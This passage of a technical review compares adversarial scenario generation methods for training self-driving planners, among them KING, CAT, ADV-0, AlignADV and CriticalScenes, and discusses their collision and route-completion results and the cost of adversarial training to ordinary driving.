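More training on ordinary driving reduced collisions in the KING scenes by 43%, but it did not improve safety at the hand-made junctions. AdvSim's experiment lacks this control for extra ordinary training. Hanselmann and colleagues had expected something like this result because the other vehicles follow fixed paths, so a planner can avoid some of them just by driving in a different style. The junction results are stronger evidence for KING, because training on both ordinary and KING data more than halved collisions there, and those scenes were not created by searching for ways to make AIM-BEV crash.

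AIM-BEV receives no sensor data, only a map-like picture of a 38 m by 38 m area covering the road ahead and to each side, with every vehicle there in its true position. Hanselmann and colleagues also used KING to attack TransFuser, which uses a camera and LiDAR, and caused collisions in at least 80% of scenes with four other vehicles. They did not retrain TransFuser, so their results can't show whether training on KING's scenes would improve a system that has to detect vehicles for itself.

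### Attacking throughout training

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, generate new attacks while the driving policy is still learning. For each scene, a forecasting model proposes 32 possible paths for one other vehicle. CAT compares them with the tested car's five most recent runs through the same scene and picks the path with the highest score:

score = P(path) × Σ P(run) × 0.99ᵏ

The sum covers the runs that the path would hit, and k is the time step of the collision. If the five runs are equally likely and any collisions come early, a path with a probability of 0.1 that hits four of them scores about 0.08, more than the 0.06 for a path with a probability of 0.3 that hits only one. As the policy learns to avoid a movement, its recent runs change and CAT picks a different one. With five stored runs, CAT takes about three seconds per scene, while the earlier STRIVE method takes about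 two and a half minutes.

The policy learns by trial and error, with a reward for progress and a penalty for crashes, so it doesn't need a recorded path to copy. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 400 recorded Waymo scenes and tested it on 100 others. They then ran CAT again on each trained policy, so the last two columns come from new attacks.

| Attacks during training | Crashes, ordinary scenes | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Crashes, newly attacked scenes | Route completed, newly attacked scenes |
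|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
| Hand-written rules | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| Generated once, before training | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| Generated throughout training | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

This is better evidence than a replay. Continual attacks cut crashes by about a third in both kinds of scene, and they worked better than attacks prepared in advance. Yet new attacks still made the best policy crash in 28.2% of scenes, and they came from the same generator that the policy had trained against. A different search might do more damage. (Two of the route figures in the attacked scenes are identical to two decimal places, including their margins of error, so one may be a copying mistake.)

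The policy's sensor input is also very simple. It comes from 72 simulated laser beams in a single flat layer, with a range of 50 m. Neighbouring beams are 5° apart, which leaves a gap of about 4.4 m at that range. The policy never has to recognise a pedestrian in a full point cloud, and CAT's attackers are all vehicles.

CAT's forecasting model stays fixed, which becomes a limitation as the policy improves. The failures that remain may need movements that the model almost never proposes. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which retrains the attacker as well. Its ideal attacker would choose another vehicle's path y with probability:

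P(y) ∝ P_traffic(y) × exp(−J(y) / τ)

Here P_traffic is the path's probability in normal traffic, J is the total reward the driving policy would earn against it, and τ controls how strongly the weighting favors harmful paths. With τ = 2, a path against which the policy would earn 4 gets about 20 times the weight of an equally probable path against which it would earn 10. The attacker learns from pairs of candidate paths, in which the program marks the path more harmful to the current policy as the better one. Because J covers the whole reward, the attacker can also search for movements that force the car off the road or bring it to a standstill. According to the paper, this training helps both learned policies and motion planners in dangerous scenes they have not encountered before.

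### The price in ordinary driving

A policy can avoid crashes by hardly moving, so a lower crash rate means little unless the car still completes its route. In CAT's results, training on hand-written attacks made the policy almost as safe under new attacks as training on continual ones did. But in ordinary scenes it completed only 62.4% of its route, compared with 72.9% for a policy trained without attacks. The hand-written attacks occupy points along the car's route, which leaves it less space to drive in, and Zhang and colleagues describe the resulting policy as over-conservative. KING's table shows a milder version of the same effect, and mixing ordinary driving into the training largely corrected it.

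Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, attribute such caution to scenes that no driver could survive. If every action ends in the same crash and the same penalty, the policy can't learn which action was better, and it becomes timid everywhere. Their method, AlignADV, trains the scene generator to favour dangerous scenes that a rule-based expert can still get through. A second model predicts how likely the current policy is to succeed in each scene, so that training can concentrate on the policy's weaknesses. Mei and colleagues report fewer collisions and more completed routes in both normal and adversarial traffic, with up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the methods they compared it with. The policy receives the states of surrounding vehicles directly, so its training doesn't include detection errors.

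Another risk is forgetting, where a policy becomes so specialised in rare cases that it fails in normal conditions. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* describes this problem and uses a two-part training schedule to prevent it. *Adv-BMT* (2025) checks for it by testing each policy in 100 unmodified Waymo scenes and in collision scenes generated from the same 100, and reports improvements in both.

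Adversarial training can also make ordinary driving worse while the main safety figure improves. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) retrained two camera-based planners, UniAD and SparseDrive, on 100 adversarial scenes mixed with 100 ordinary ones, and found this effect in one of them. To make each adversarial scene, their program rebuilds a recorded street from Gaussians and sends another vehicle into the tested car's path so that both arrive at the same moment. The car's recorded path now ends in a collision, the reverse of AdvSim's rule, so the program computes a new path that swerves or brakes.

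The closed-loop test used NeuroNCAP, an independent benchmark of 2,000 simulated near-collisions built with different reconstruction software. The ordinary results come from open-loop tests on nuScenes recordings.

| Planner | Closed-loop collisions, NeuroNCAP | Distance from human path at 3 s, ordinary driving | Plans with a collision at 3 s, ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 66.7% → 65.2% | 1.77 m → 1.73 m | 1.01% → 0.96% |
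| SparseDrive | 52.7% → 28.2% | 0.95 m → 1.62 m | 0.23% → 0.34% |

SparseDrive's collisions on the benchmark nearly halved, but in ordinary traffic its plans ended 71% further from the human driver's path. That alone need not be dangerous, but the share of its plans that collided also rose by about half. This share was very low to begin with, and the increase amounts to about one extra colliding plan in every 900. Theocharous and colleagues describe UniAD's ordinary driving as largely unchanged but do not discuss SparseDrive's.

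The 28.2% figure may also overstate the improvement. SparseDrive's closed-loop driving was best after the second of five rounds of retraining and then got worse, so Theocharous and colleagues reported the second-round version. Choosing a version by its closed-loop results tends to make those results better than they would be on new scenes. The researchers also checked whether the gain came from nine evasive paths they had added to SparseDrive's original 18 options. Without retraining, the extra paths raised collisions to 57.0%. But they did not retrain a version on ordinary scenes alone, which had removed many of AIM-BEV's collisions.

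UniAD's results suggest that improvements in open-loop tests like AdvSim's may not carry over to closed loop. In open-loop tests on 20 new critical scenes, retraining cut the average distance between its plan and the correct path after three seconds from 16.8 m to 2.0 m. In closed loop, its collision rate barely changed, and it hit oncoming vehicles slightly more often. Theocharous and colleagues suspect that SparseDrive benefited more because it could choose from ready-made evasive paths, but they did not test this. Wang and colleagues tested the retrained P3 only in open loop, with a single five-second plan per scene, so its improvement might also be quite different if the car could replan.
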